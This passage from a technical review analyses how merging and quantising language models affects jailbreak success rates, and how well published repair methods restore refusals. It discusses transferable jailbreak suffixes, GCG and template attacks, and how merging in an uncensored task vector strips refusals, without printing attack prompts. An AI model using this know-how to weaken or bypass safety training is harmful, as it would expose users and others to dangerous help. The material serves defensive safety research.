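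These merges refused nearly every plain request, as the previous section reported, but fulfilled between 61% and 89% of requests with the suffix. The table compares this result with two other tests. For the GCG column, the researchers searched for jailbreaks on the unmerged backbone and tried them on the merges. For the middle column, they tried their own suffix on the fine-tuned models without merging them, and each figure is an average over the five models for that backbone.

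| Backbone | GCG from the backbone, on merges | New suffix, on unmerged fine-tunes | New suffix, on merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 37.8% | 65.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.0% | 31.8% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.4% | 33.2% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16.3% | 48.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 19.8% | 42.2% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 23.5% | 34.8% | 74.8% |

As the paper describes it, the search produces a suffix for a particular request, and each of the ten splits uses different source models. The "single" suffix in the title is therefore one that works on a merge it was not made for, rather than one that works for every request on every merge.

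Two people sorted 50 of the harmful answers from the Llama 2 7B merges and found 34 specific enough to be useful, 16 vague or incomplete, and none that were gibberish. If that sample is typical, about 45% of requests to these merges received a specific harmful answer, compared with the headline figure of 66%.

Jailbreaks found on the backbone by ordinary searches gave much less consistent results. GCG jailbreaks worked on 11% to 24% of requests, while AutoDAN jailbreaks worked on anywhere from 3% on the Llama 2 13B merges to 77% on the DeepSeek merges. Some jailbreaks therefore survive merging, but the paper doesn't give their success rates on the backbones, so the share that survives is unknown.

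### Why precision made so little difference here

The study also ran the Llama 2 7B merges at lower precision. For six merging methods, the suffix's success rate at INT8 or NF4 stayed within 2.5 percentage points of its rate at FP16. The rate varied far more with the choice of fine-tuned models, from an average of 44% for one merged pair to 76% for another.

This differs from the Vicuna results, where 4-bit quantisation lowered the success rate of every automated search by at least 28 points. Much of the difference comes from the studies' baselines. Vicuna's 94.6% for PAIR was measured on the same model that the search had used. After quantisation, the jailbreaks had to transfer to a changed model, and the rate fell. The 65.8% for the Llama 2 7B merges was already a transfer rate, because the search never used those merges. Any jailbreak that depended on the source models' exact weights had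 already failed on the merges at FP16, so quantisation had fewer fragile jailbreaks left to disable.

The two searches also had different aims. PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG were used to find prompts that worked on one copy of Vicuna. The newer search was for a suffix that worked on a range of merges, which favours suffixes that don't rely on small details of the weights. That robustness seems to extend to quantisation. Rounding to 4 bits typically changes weights by about a tenth of their size, while the published fine-tunes that Han and Takahashi measured mostly differed from their originals by less than 4%. If the fine-tunes in this study changed about as little, the suffix still worked after a larger change than the one it was designed for.

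The studies also differ in their models and judges, so starting points are only the most likely explanation. An easy test would be to run the suffix on the merges used in the search, at full precision and at 4 bits, and see whether the rate falls as it did for Vicuna.

### Inherited or created by merging

The suffix worked about twice as well on merged models as on unmerged fine-tunes. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* gives two conflicting explanations for this. In one place it attributes the vulnerability mainly to merging rather than to ordinary fine-tuning. Elsewhere it attributes the same results to a weakness inherited from the backbone, and says that merging itself does not degrade safety.

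The experiments don't show which of these is right, because the researchers never tried the suffix on the unmerged backbones. If it works on 35% of requests to the Llama 3 8B backbone, then fine-tuning changed little and merging doubled the rate. If it works on 70%, then the merges are only as vulnerable as the backbone, and fine-tuning gave some protection that merging removed.

There is a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Averaging two fine-tuned models can bring the result closer to the backbone than either of them. If their task vectors are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the distance of an even average from the backbone is

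√(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71

times the distance of each parent. A weakness of the backbone that fine-tuning had partly covered up could therefore come back in the merge without merging having created anything. (With coefficients of 1 for both task vectors, the merge would instead end up 1.41 times as far away.)

A third explanation is that the suffixes may suit merges better than single fine-tunes, because the search used merged models throughout. A separate comparison in the paper gives this some support. When the researchers ran GCG on a merge instead of on the backbone, with as much computation as their own method, its success rate on other merges rose from 20.7% to 34.0% for Llama 2 7B and from 19.8% to 48.4% for Qwen 7B. Some of that gain may come from the change in computation.

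Suffixes made for merges of one backbone worked much less well on merges of another, so the backbone clearly matters in some way. But these backbones, like those in Tan and colleagues' results, are safety-trained chat models, so a weakness that their merges share may have arisen after pretraining.

### Old jailbreaks on merges and their unmerged bases

Ma and colleagues did test the unmerged models. Besides the plain requests described in the previous section, SkillSafe-Bench includes several kinds of jailbreak, each tried on 50 requests. One test uses six well-known public prompt templates and scores the most compliant of the six answers. It uses the same templates on parent and child models without adapting them to either, so it tests old jailbreaks. The table gives the attack success rates for models merged at a coefficient of 0.6.

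| | Unmerged | With mathematics | With an uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76% | 70% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 14% | 72% |

Merging in a mathematics skill left the rates roughly unchanged. The largest change, a rise of 16 points in the 14B Qwen model, is within the margin of error for 50 requests. Jailbreaks that worked on a model generally still worked on its merges, and a model that resisted them still did so after a harmless merge. This is much better evidence than the suffix study that merged models inherit jailbreak vulnerabilities, although it covers public templates rather than suffixes.

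The benchmark also shows that plain requests reveal little about how easily a model can be jailbroken. Gemma's mathematics merge fulfilled 2% of plain harmful requests, the lowest rate of any model in the benchmark, but 60% when they were put in a jailbreak template. Ma and colleagues emphasise that such a merge looks safe when it isn't, but the unmerged Gemma looks equally safe and is equally easy to jailbreak.

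Merging can create a weakness when one parent is unsafe. Adding the uncensored model's task vector to Phi-4-mini raised its rate of compliance with the jailbreak templates from 16% to 72%, far more than chance would explain. The same kind of merge made no clear difference in the three models that already complied more than half the time, presumably because they had little resistance left to remove.

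### New searches on Qwen, Llama and Mistral merges

Ma and colleagues also ran GCG separately on each model, which tests for new jailbreaks. The next table compares these results with those for plain requests, on the same 50 requests and again at a coefficient of 0.6.

| | Unmerged, plain | Unmerged, GCG | Mathematics, plain | Mathematics, GCG | Uncensored, plain | Uncensored, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
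| Qwen2.5 7B | 24% | 48% | 10% | 28% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 22% | 6% | 12% | 30% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 50% | 50% | 64% | 54% | 58% | 68% |

On plain requests, the Qwen and Llama mathematics merges looked about equally safe. Under GCG, Qwen's fulfilled 28% of requests and Llama's 12%, a gap only just larger than its margin of error. A longer search made the difference clearer, as Qwen's rate rose to 40% while Llama's stayed at 12%. The gap was wider still with the public templates, which worked on 66% to 76% of requests to Qwen's mathematics merges and 22% to 24% of those to Llama's across the coefficients that Ma and colleagues tried.

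Qwen was already vulnerable before merging. The unmerged model fulfilled 48% of requests under GCG, more than any of its mathematics merges. The merge that added a coding skill fulfilled 50%. The highest rate for any Qwen merge was 62%, with a parent fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and even the difference between that and 48% could be due to chance.

Qwen's rate under GCG fell from 48% to 28% after the mathematics merge, but this is not good evidence that the merge protects against jailbreaks. The templates worked about as well on the merge as on the original. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower GCG rate to the same problem with scoring copyright requests that made the mathematics merges look safer on plain requests.

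The results of two weaker attacks support the same conclusion. A version of PAIR that relied on a small language model worked on 16% of requests to the merged Qwen model and 8% to the merged Llama model. Crescendo, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, worked on 20% of requests to the unmerged Qwen model and 14% after it was merged with an uncensored one. The rates are low partly because these attacks had little computing power, so they are more useful for comparing models than for judging how safe any of them is.

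An attack can even make a model less likely to comply. With the whole uncensored task vector added, Qwen fulfilled 66% of plain requests but only 58% under GCG. The attack success rate can therefore understate how much harm a model will help with.

A model's apparent robustness also depends on which attack the tester chooses. GCG succeeded with only 4% of requests on Gemma's mathematics merge and 32% on Phi-4-mini's, but the templates succeeded with 60% on Gemma's and 14% on Phi-4-mini's. A tester who ran only GCG would have judged Gemma the safest of the six models. Ma and colleagues call Phi-4-mini robust and Gemma fragile based on the template results, and attribute Gemma's low GCG rate to the short search. Their reading is reasonable, because even when each model is judged by the attack that worked better on it, the success rate for Phi-4-mini is well below the rates for Gemma and both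 Qwen models.

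## What repair experiments show about where safety is lost

If quantising a model removes its refusals, but leaving a small set of weights unrounded preserves them, then rounding those weights probably caused the loss. Two comparisons would make this inference reliable. The first is with a model in which a random set of weights of the same size is left unrounded, because sparing any large set reduces the total rounding error. The second is with the original model. If the repaired model refuses far more than the original did, the repair has added something new, and its success is little evidence of what quantisation or merging removed.

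### Patching weights after quantisation

*Q-resafe* describes a patch for models that have already been quantised. Chen and colleagues give the same prompts to the full-precision original and the quantised model, and label the original's answer as the better one in each pair. They then use DPO to train the quantised model to prefer the original's answers. The training adjusts a LoRA adapter, and they round its changes to the quantised model's format before adding them to that model's weights.

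Only some weights receive changes. The patch scores each one by

importance = |weight × gradient|

where the gradient is how fast the loss on an answer changes with that weight. It updates the top-scoring share and recalculates the scores every 1,000 steps. The default share is 60%, which is hard to square with the paper's description of "only the most essential portion" of the weights.

The table shows how a 4-bit version of the Llama 2 7B chat model changed as the share grew. Before quantisation, the model fulfilled 0.3% of the harmful requests and scored 6.65 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation test.

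| Share of weights patched | Harmful-compliance rate | MT-Bench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 6.4 | – |
| 20% | 13.9% | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 7.1 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 1.6% | 7.2 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 7.3 | 2.1 |

Patching the top fifth achieved about 70% of the full improvement, but this doesn't show that the lost refusals sit mostly there. The table has no row for a random fifth, and training one might have worked nearly as well, since Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning can work around weights it isn't allowed to change. Chen and colleagues argue that the jump to 42.2% in the first row proves the value of identifying critical weights, but that row is the model without a patch. The row with no selection is the last one, and it has the joint-lowest rate, so selection mainly saves time.

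The results for ordinary DPO suggest the same thing. On a model quantised with QLoRA, it reduced harmful compliance to 2.4%, the same rate as the patch, but took 3.8 GPU hours instead of 1.2. Supervised fine-tuning left the rate at 26.9%. Harmful compliance here depended heavily on the training method and hardly at all on which weights were trained.

Rounding also probably did not cause most of the damage. The unpatched model's 42.2% is almost identical to the rate for QLoRA after fine-tuning on ten harmless conversations, and QLoRA was nearly as unsafe at 8 bits. The patch therefore probably reversed the effects of fine-tuning. It also raised the MT-Bench score above the original model's, so it must have added something beyond what quantisation had removed.

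The failures that remained after patching may be more informative about rounding than those the patch repaired. Patched models fulfilled 1.6% of requests at 8 bits, 1.8% at 4 bits, 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. Rounding error would be expected to produce this pattern, with almost no loss of safety at 8 and 4 bits and a growing loss at 3 and 2.

### Leaving critical weights unrounded

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of their repair that involves no training, which gives much cleaner evidence. They identified the critical weights in the original Llama model, kept those at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. They compared the result with ordinary 4-bit AWQ under six settings for how randomly the model picks its words. On average, the full-precision model fulfilled 24.6% of harmful requests, the AWQ version 36.4% and the version with protected weights 25.0%.

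(The paper's text sets AWQ's worst rate, 42.4%, against 29.8% at full precision, but the detailed results show that these come from different settings. The matched pairs are 25.1% and 42.4% under one setting, and 29.8% and 37.1% under the other.)

Nearly all of the safety loss disappeared, although the model was not taught any new refusals. This is good evidence that rounding itself removed the original refusals, but weaker evidence about which weights held them. If the default share of 60% applies here too, most of the protected model's weights were left unrounded. Leaving a random 60% of weights unrounded would also cut the squared rounding error by about 60%, and shrink the overall change from roughly 10% of the weights' size to 6%.

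Protection on this scale uses up most of the memory that quantisation saves:

average bits per weight = 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2

A model with 8 billion weights would take 11.2 gigabytes, compared with 4 for the plain 4-bit version and 8 for an 8-bit version, which usually preserves refusals anyway. With 20% of the weights protected, the average would be 6.4 bits per weight, or 6.4 gigabytes in total, which would be a much better tradeoff if it works.

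Al Hakim and colleagues use a more discriminating score in what they call critical weight protection:

safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary requests

Sensitivity is the average squared gradient, measured on 128 examples of each kind, and β is normally 1. Subtracting sensitivity on ordinary requests makes sense because a weight can matter for refusals simply by mattering for everything. A weight that scores 5 on harmful requests and 4 on ordinary ones has a safety score of 1, so it ranks below a weight that scores 3 and 1, which has a safety score of 2. Al Hakim and colleagues add a similar score for social bias, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantise the rest with AWQ.

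They tested three models on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages. The table gives the share of answers that a model judge rated safe.

| | Full precision | AWQ | AWQ with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, English | 87.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
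| Qwen2.5 7B, Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 89.1% |
| Gemma 7B, English | 92.9% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 7B, Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 62.4% |

All three models lost more safety outside English, and GPTQ did more damage than AWQ. GPTQ cut Llama's share of safe answers in Arabic from 31.9% to 15.3%, and Qwen's from 81.4% to 72.3%, although Qwen's English score didn't change. One possible reason for the larger loss outside English is that GPTQ and AWQ usually use English sample text. A developer who tests a quantised model only in English could miss most of the loss.

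The last column is much harder to interpret. Llama's safe answers in Korean rose to 66.1%, compared with 15.2% for the unquantised parent. Leaving weights as they were can't restore refusals that the parent never gave, so something else must have changed. The judge had a separate category for unrelated or nonsensical answers, so a drop in those could have raised the safe share. A difference in the chat template might also have contributed. Whatever the cause, we can't use a gain of 51 points over the parent to locate AWQ's loss of 6 points.

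In English, quantisation had done little damage to repair. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should refuse, the Llama model gave harmful answers to 6.1% at full precision and 6.0% with AWQ. Protecting 60%, 40% or 20% of the weights, chosen by Al Hakim and colleagues' score, brought this to 4.3%, 5.1% or 4.8%. They conclude that their score preserves safety better than the older *Q-resafe* score, but on this test *Q-resafe* did better at all three shares (3.8%, 4.0% and 3.4%). Both scores reduced harmful answers in a model that quantisation had not made less safe on this test, so these results don't show that either score identifies the weights responsible for safety loss.

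General ability held up. Al Hakim and colleagues call the win rates on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval comparable to the original model's. But protecting only 20% of the weights lowered Llama's score on the multiple-choice SafetyBench from 76.5% to 73.8%.

### Changing what the rounding procedure minimises

Instead of sparing weights, one can round them all but aim for a different result. Standard methods try to minimise the reconstruction error of each layer:

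reconstruction error = ‖WX − Q(W)Q(X)‖²

Here W stands for the layer's weights, X for its inputs and Q for rounding, and the bars mean that one squares all the differences and adds them up. (Methods that round only the weights leave X as it is.)

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, replace this with an objective based on the words the whole model would produce:

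loss = KL(chat model ‖ quantised model) − α × KL(pretrained model ‖ quantised model)

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is 0 when they match. The first term pulls the quantised model towards the safety-trained chat model it was made from, and the second pushes it away from the pretrained model. For each input, the first term covers the 500 words or word pieces to which the chat model gives the highest probabilities, and the second covers the 500 whose probabilities fine-tuning changed most.

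The method leaves the weights frozen. It learns rotations and scalings to apply before rounding, which would cancel out exactly without the rounding. It needs 128 samples of ordinary text and no harmful requests, and it takes about 26 minutes for a 7B model, compared with 22 for the method it builds on.

A model can lose refusals even when the reconstruction error is small, because the error counts every difference equally, whatever its effect on the answer. Suppose a model gives these scores to four possible openings for its answer and always picks the one with the highest score.

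| Opening | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot" | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| "Sure" | 1.80 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| "The" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| "Well" | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.30 |
| Squared error | – | 0.045 | 0.18 |

By the usual measure, version B's error relative to the original is four times version A's, but version B still refuses while version A complies. A smaller error can also do more damage to refusal inside the model, where layers pass on activations rather than scores for words, because only a small part of the activations decides whether the model refuses.

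Wee and colleagues compared four objectives on Llama 3.1 8B, with both weights and activations quantised to 4 bits. MMLU is the general-knowledge test used earlier.

| Objective | Reconstruction error | Perplexity | MMLU | SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | – | 7.23 | 68.3% | 62.6% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.437 | 8.37 | 62.2% | 57.2% |
| KL to the chat model | 0.449 | 8.28 | 62.3% | 58.0% |
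| KL, likeliest words only | 0.457 | 8.29 | 62.8% | 57.5% |
| Alignment-aware | 0.456 | 8.41 | 62.7% | 60.1% |

The objective with the lowest error had the lowest safety score, and the alignment-aware one recovered a little over half of the lost safety score. So the argument is right that reconstruction error and perplexity are poor guides to safety. But SafetyBench scores don't show whether the method restores refusals, since Kharinaev and colleagues' abliterated Llama, which was modified to stop refusing, did as well on SafetyBench as the original. The drop in MMLU also suggests that some of the SafetyBench loss came from general damage to the model.

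The size of the gain is also uncertain. With other values of α or other numbers of words, the score varied between 57.0% and 60.1% with no steady trend, and the headline result uses the best combination. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, the advantage over the strongest competing method was less than one point. A comparison on AdvBench requests with Qwen2 7B is more directly relevant, and Wee and colleagues report that their method did best there on refusals and SafetyBench together.

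Their objective may also do more than preserve what was there. They argue that its full-vocabulary form, with α at 1, is lowest when the quantised model matches the chat model exactly, but this is a mistake. Take two openings, and let r be the quantised model's probability of refusing. If the chat model refuses with probability 0.9 and the pretrained one with 0.2, the part of the loss that depends on r is

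−0.7 × log(r) + 0.7 × log(1 − r)

which falls without limit as r approaches 1. The loss rewards a model for refusing more than its parent did, and for dropping any wording that the pretrained model favoured. This probably explains why two simpler versions of the loss destroyed the model at α = 1, with perplexities of about 69,000 and 210,000. Restricting the second term to the words that fine-tuning changed most kept the perplexity at 8.43.

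### Using quantisation to repair fine-tuning

*Q-realign* goes further and uses the quantisation step to undo a loss that happened before it. Tan and colleagues start from the original chat model and find, for each layer, a flat boundary that separates its activations for harmful requests from those for harmless ones. Such boundaries sorted more than 90% of test requests correctly in every layer. Then they quantise the fine-tuned model with two aims. For harmless inputs, each layer's output should stay close to what it was. For harmful inputs, the activations should land well on the harmful side of the original boundary:

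loss for a harmful input = λ × log(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the signed distance score from the boundary, positive on the harmful side, and λ sets how much this aim counts. The loss is large when a harmful request looks harmless to the layer, and close to zero when the two are well separated. The procedure used 150 harmful and 50 harmless examples.

The table shows the results at 8 bits for models fine-tuned on Alpaca data of which a tenth was harmful. Accuracy is on MMLU.

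| | Harmful compliance, fine-tuned | Harmful compliance, repaired | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 44.2% | 8.7% | 48.3% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.4% | 5.8% | 74.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67.1% | 4.0% | 68.8% | 66.5% |

These repairs are large and reduce accuracy by no more than one to two points. Repairing a 7B model took 40 minutes on a consumer graphics card. The size of the effect is surprising, because ordinary 8-bit rounding changes the weights by less than 1%. Most of the repair must come from the settings the method learns, which include how far to clip the largest weights. All the weights go through this process, so the result can't show that the damage is confined to a few of them.

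The result does suggest that fine-tuning had left much of the mechanism for refusing in place, because a handful of learned scales and cut-offs could hardly have produced refusals from scratch. PTST, a rival repair in the same experiments, supports this. It leaves the safety instructions out of the prompt during fine-tuning and puts them back when people use the model. That alone brought Llama's rate down to 15.0%.

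At lower precision, a low rate of harmful responses can be misleading. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the repaired Llama model fulfilled 13.6% of harmful requests and kept 45.4% accuracy on MMLU. With both at 4 bits, it fulfilled only 2.9%, but its accuracy fell to 28.4%, little better than guessing among the test's four options. Tan and colleagues rightly attribute that low rate to a broken model, and they saw the same thing when they used only harmful examples for the repair. They did not test whether the working models had become more likely to refuse harmless requests with alarming wording, which is the obvious risk of pushing activations towards refusal.

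### Training that tolerates noise

A developer could also act before quantisation, by making refusals less sensitive to changes in the weights. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short second stage to ordinary safety training. Ordinary training follows the slope of the loss at the model's current weights. The second stage estimates a slope from two points on either side:

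estimated slope = (loss at θ + βv − loss at θ − βv) / 2β

where θ is the current weights, v a random direction and β the size of the nudge. Say the loss is 0.10 at the current weights, which is the lowest point nearby, but 0.50 a distance of 0.1 to the right and 0.30 the same distance to the left. The ordinary slope is zero, so ordinary training would stop. The estimate is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.2 = 1, and the model moves left, away from the steeper side. Repeated in many directions, such steps should carry it towards the middle of its safety basin.

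This method is slow to converge, so Liu and colleagues use it only for a few steps after normal training, and only on the layers where noise or trial quantisation raises the safety loss most. They prove that, for a smooth loss and a model that has finished its first stage of training, one small enough step narrows the expected gap between the loss at the model's own weights and the average loss around them. The proof concerns the training loss, not how often the model refuses, but they report that the extra steps also improved robustness in practice while preserving safety.

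In one of their comparisons, the layers most sensitive to noise and rounding were not the ones that standard importance scores picked out, including the score *Q-resafe* uses. A weight can be essential to refusing and still tolerate rounding well, so a method that protects the weights ranked most important may protect many that rounding would not have harmed.

### Choosing and trimming what goes into a merge

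Hammoud and colleagues make merges safer by changing only the merging coefficients. The automatic methods they used chose coefficients using questions on the expert model's subject, so they added harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers. They report merges that did well on both the expert's subject and safety. The uncensored Qwen merges in SkillSafe-Bench show why this can help. A search based only on mathematics questions would not rule out a coefficient of 0.6, although it gave nearly twice as much harmful compliance as 0.2.

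If better coefficients are enough to restore a merged model's safety, the loss came from the proportions in which the parent models were mixed. But a search over coefficients can only find merges that are possible with those parents. For Mistral 7B v0.3, every coefficient tested in SkillSafe-Bench gave a rate above the unmerged model's 48%.

Farn and colleagues' *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* averages a fine-tuned model with its safety-trained original, which requires no safety data. This works well if refusals return faster than the new skill fades. Averaging has the same effect as lowering the coefficient of a single task vector, so SkillSafe-Bench indicates how much the speed of that return varies. Removing a fifth of the vector moved the uncensored Llama model about two-fifths of the way back to the original's refusal rate. For Mistral's mathematics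 model, removing two-fifths had no effect, and the refusal rate came close to the original's only after four-fifths was removed.

SafeMERGE checks whether fine-tuning has moved each layer away from the direction of the original safety training. It merges only the layers that have drifted, combining each with its safer counterpart, and leaves the others unchanged. This should preserve more of the skill gained in fine-tuning than averaging every layer, if the damage is confined to a few layers. If refusal depends on most of the network, as the cache experiments suggested for Yi-1.5 9B, SafeMERGE would have few layers to leave unchanged.

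SubSafe-Merge is more selective still, and removes only the part of a task vector that lies in the safety subspace, the set of directions in weight space that control refusal. With a single safety direction u of length 1, the calculation is

trimmed vector = τ − (τ · u) × u

where τ · u multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. Take a model with two weights and u = (0.6, 0.8).

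| | Mathematics | Uncensored |
|---|---|---|
| Task vector τ | (0.70, −0.60) | (−0.50, −0.80) |
| τ · u | −0.06 | −0.94 |
| Part removed | (−0.036, −0.048) | (−0.564, −0.752) |
| Trimmed vector | (0.736, −0.552) | (0.064, −0.048) |
| Share of squared length removed | 0.4% | 99.3% |

Trimming removes little of the mathematics vector but almost all of the uncensored one. Both trimmed vectors are at right angles to u, so adding them no longer moves the model along the safety direction.

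Projection works less well on real task vectors. Given the overlaps that Ma and colleagues measured, it should remove nearly all of the abliterated Qwen model's vector. But it would barely change two other harmful vectors, one from the Qwen model fine-tuned to comply and one from Mistral's mathematics model. A safety subspace of this kind therefore captures one way that a model can lose its refusals but misses at least one other.

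Projection also cannot fix a base model that was already weak, because it trims only what the merge adds. Even a perfect version would just return Mistral to its original 48%.

### Repairs tested against jailbreaks

Researchers have tested most of these repairs only on fixed sets of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues also varied how their models picked words, which is a harder test but still uses the same requests. Al Hakim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try adaptive jailbreaks.

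*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* is a rare exception, because it tested safety-aware merging against its own jailbreak. On merges of Llama 2 7B, the defence lowered the attack success rate only from 65.8% to 63.2%. These merges already refused nearly every plain request, so the defence had no visible loss of safety to reverse. If the suffix exploits a weakness that all the fine-tuned parents inherited from the backbone, merging them with different coefficients or layers would not remove it. The small effect fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, since a defence designed around plain requests might also fail against a weakness that merging had created.

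A repair that aims to restore the parent can at best make the child as safe as the parent, which may not be very safe against jailbreaks. For Vicuna 13B, a patch that made the quantised model behave exactly like its parent would also bring back the jailbreaks that rounding had disabled. To make the model safer than its parent, a developer has to train it against jailbreaks, then search the finished 4-bit or merged version for new ones.
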